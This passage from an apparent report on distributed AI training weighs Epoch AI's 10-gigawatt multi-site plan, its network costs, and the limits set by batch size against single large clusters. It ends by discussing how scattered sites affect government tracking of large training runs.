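A slower run also falls further behind the frontier before it finishes. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold per year, so it would grow more than eightfold during the serving fleet's 489-day run, compared with 1.5-fold during the single cluster's 93 days. Part-time chips are therefore more useful as an addition to a permanent core than on their own. In Google's scavenging experiment, for example, doubling the compute for half of the work cut the running time to 75% of the original.

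### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan

The most detailed published estimate of how far multi-site training could go is Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov's October 2025 analysis for Epoch AI. It plans a much larger version of the private-fiber case, drawing 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that the largest runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

Sevilla and Troynikov start from the 23 gas plants with spare capacity, all in the eastern half of the United States. The one with the most to spare, in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could over a year. They don't expect these particular plants to be available, and use them only as evidence that power of this kind exists. They also cite Norris and colleagues, who found that the US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new data centers if these agreed to throttle their chips for 22 hours a year. That is 0.25%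 of the time, far less than the training time a serving fleet would lose during the working day.

Ten gigawatts would run about 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% of their theoretical speed, they would perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, 100 times as many as Grok 4's training took and about 800 times as many as the running example. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token. Every site computes gradients on a share of the batch in proportion to its capacity, so the smaller sites don't delay the larger ones.

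Over links of 6,000 terabits per second, synchronization would lengthen the run by at most 5% even if none of it overlapped with the computing. The cost looks small as well:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laying and buying the fiber | 4,800 km at about $60,000 per km, 120 fiber pairs | $290 million |
| Switches | About 240 per site at roughly $20,000 each | $120 million |
| Data center construction | About $12 million per megawatt of computing equipment | $90 billion |
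| Server racks | 51,000 at $3 million each | $150 billion |

The network costs $410 million in total, less than half a percent of the construction cost. However, the list seems to leave out the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. The switches at each site have about 15,000 ports of 800 gigabits per second, so 23 sites need almost 350,000 transceivers. At an assumed $10,000 each, they would cost $3.5 billion, more than eight times as much as the rest of the network. The total would still be only about 4% of the construction cost, so the conclusion that the network is affordable holds.

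Real networks are approaching some of these numbers. Internet2's *Building hyperscale infrastructure for AI research* describes a private network for AI training that will connect five US data centers along more than 3,400 km. Internet2's engineers reached 57.6 terabits per second (Tbps) on a single fiber pair over 300 km. That makes Epoch AI's assumption of 51.2 Tbps per pair realistic, since its sites are about 200 km apart on average. But the whole network has a capacity of 138 Tbps, about a fortieth of a single link in Epoch AI's plan. That capacity is closer to the running example, where each site needs 25 Tbps.

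The plan depends most heavily on its batches of 1.1 billion tokens, a size that Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. If batches couldn't grow beyond that, the 3.7 million GPUs would process each batch in 0.27 seconds and then need 0.22 seconds to synchronize, and utilization could fall to about 55%. More bandwidth would shorten synchronization until the 24 milliseconds of travel time became the limit. Low-communication training would also raise utilization, but it has its own statistical loss.

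Epoch AI doesn't predict that companies will build this network soon. It expects them to keep building single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to scatter their training only when they can't get enough power in one place, mostly at scales above 10 gigawatts. One advantage it sees in scattering is that smaller loads get grid connections sooner, since requests for more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process.

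Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate for training over the public internet is less optimistic. The largest active network it found, Covenant AI's Templar, had an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 1/300 that of a frontier data center. Templar would need just over two years for the running example. From comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin, Epoch AI concludes that such networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and that the current growth could last three to six years. To catch up with the frontier in five and a half years, the networks would need that growth to last close to the six-year maximum.

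### Reasons to expect one big cluster

Some of the doubts about multi-site training concern synchronous training in general. Patel and colleagues point out that if one chip is 10% slow, the entire run is 10% slow. In a run at ByteDance, the GPUs gradually fell from 40% to 30% of their theoretical speed as more and more chips became slightly slower. On a million GPUs, that would be like leaving 250,000 idle, or more than $10 billion worth of equipment. The problem exists inside a single building too, and separate learners reduce it. One chip running 10% slow among the 8,000 of the running example slows a synchronous run by 10%, but it reduces the combined throughput of 8 independent learners by only about 1.25%, because it delays just one of them.

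Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* argues that moving data will limit training beyond 2 × 10²⁸ operations, and that delays alone will stop it at about 2 × 10³¹, wherever the chips are. The 10-gigawatt plan is 2.5 times past the first limit, but it assumes much larger batches, which the paper mentions as the way around these limits. The paper and the plan therefore agree more than their numbers suggest, and both depend on how far batches can grow.

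The sites in the running example need only one exchange every 10 seconds. Transformer attributes the difficulty to chips having to update one another several times per second, but that applies only within a site.

The best reason to build a single campus is that it can run every method that works across distant sites, plus those that need constant communication. If researchers found a better architecture that needed constant communication, a company with 23 medium-sized sites couldn't use it at full scale. The current trend favors scattered sites, since reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation are easy to distribute, but nobody knows whether it will last. Scattered sites also need permits from more authorities and have more links that can fail. Some companies are planning for large single campuses. Crusoe, which builds data centers, says its 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming could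 grow to 10 gigawatts, as much power as Epoch AI's 23 sites together.

The leading labs' network research also still focuses on fast connections between GPUs in large clusters. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) presents a new protocol for these connections, developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. This is weak evidence against multi-site training, because each site would need a fast internal network anyway, but it suggests that OpenAI doesn't expect low-communication methods to make such networks unnecessary.

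### Why it matters for oversight

How well scattered chips can replace a cluster affects how governments can keep track of large training runs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls centralized computing an attractive lever for regulation, because large data centers are easy to detect and few organizations own them. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) relied partly on this. It required reports on any cluster of machines in a single data center with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A separate rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever the chips were. Eight sites with a capacity of 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second each would have stayed below the cluster limit, yet at 30% of their theoretical speed they could together have passed the model limit in about six days.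 (Epoch AI's plan would have exceeded the cluster limit, since even its smallest site has more than five times that capacity.) President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). A rule based on total compute is harder to avoid by splitting a run, but it is also harder to enforce, because an inspector can find a large campus without the owner's help but can't count a run's operations that way. Epoch AI concludes that regulation which relies on large data centers can't reach models small enough to be trained over the internet.
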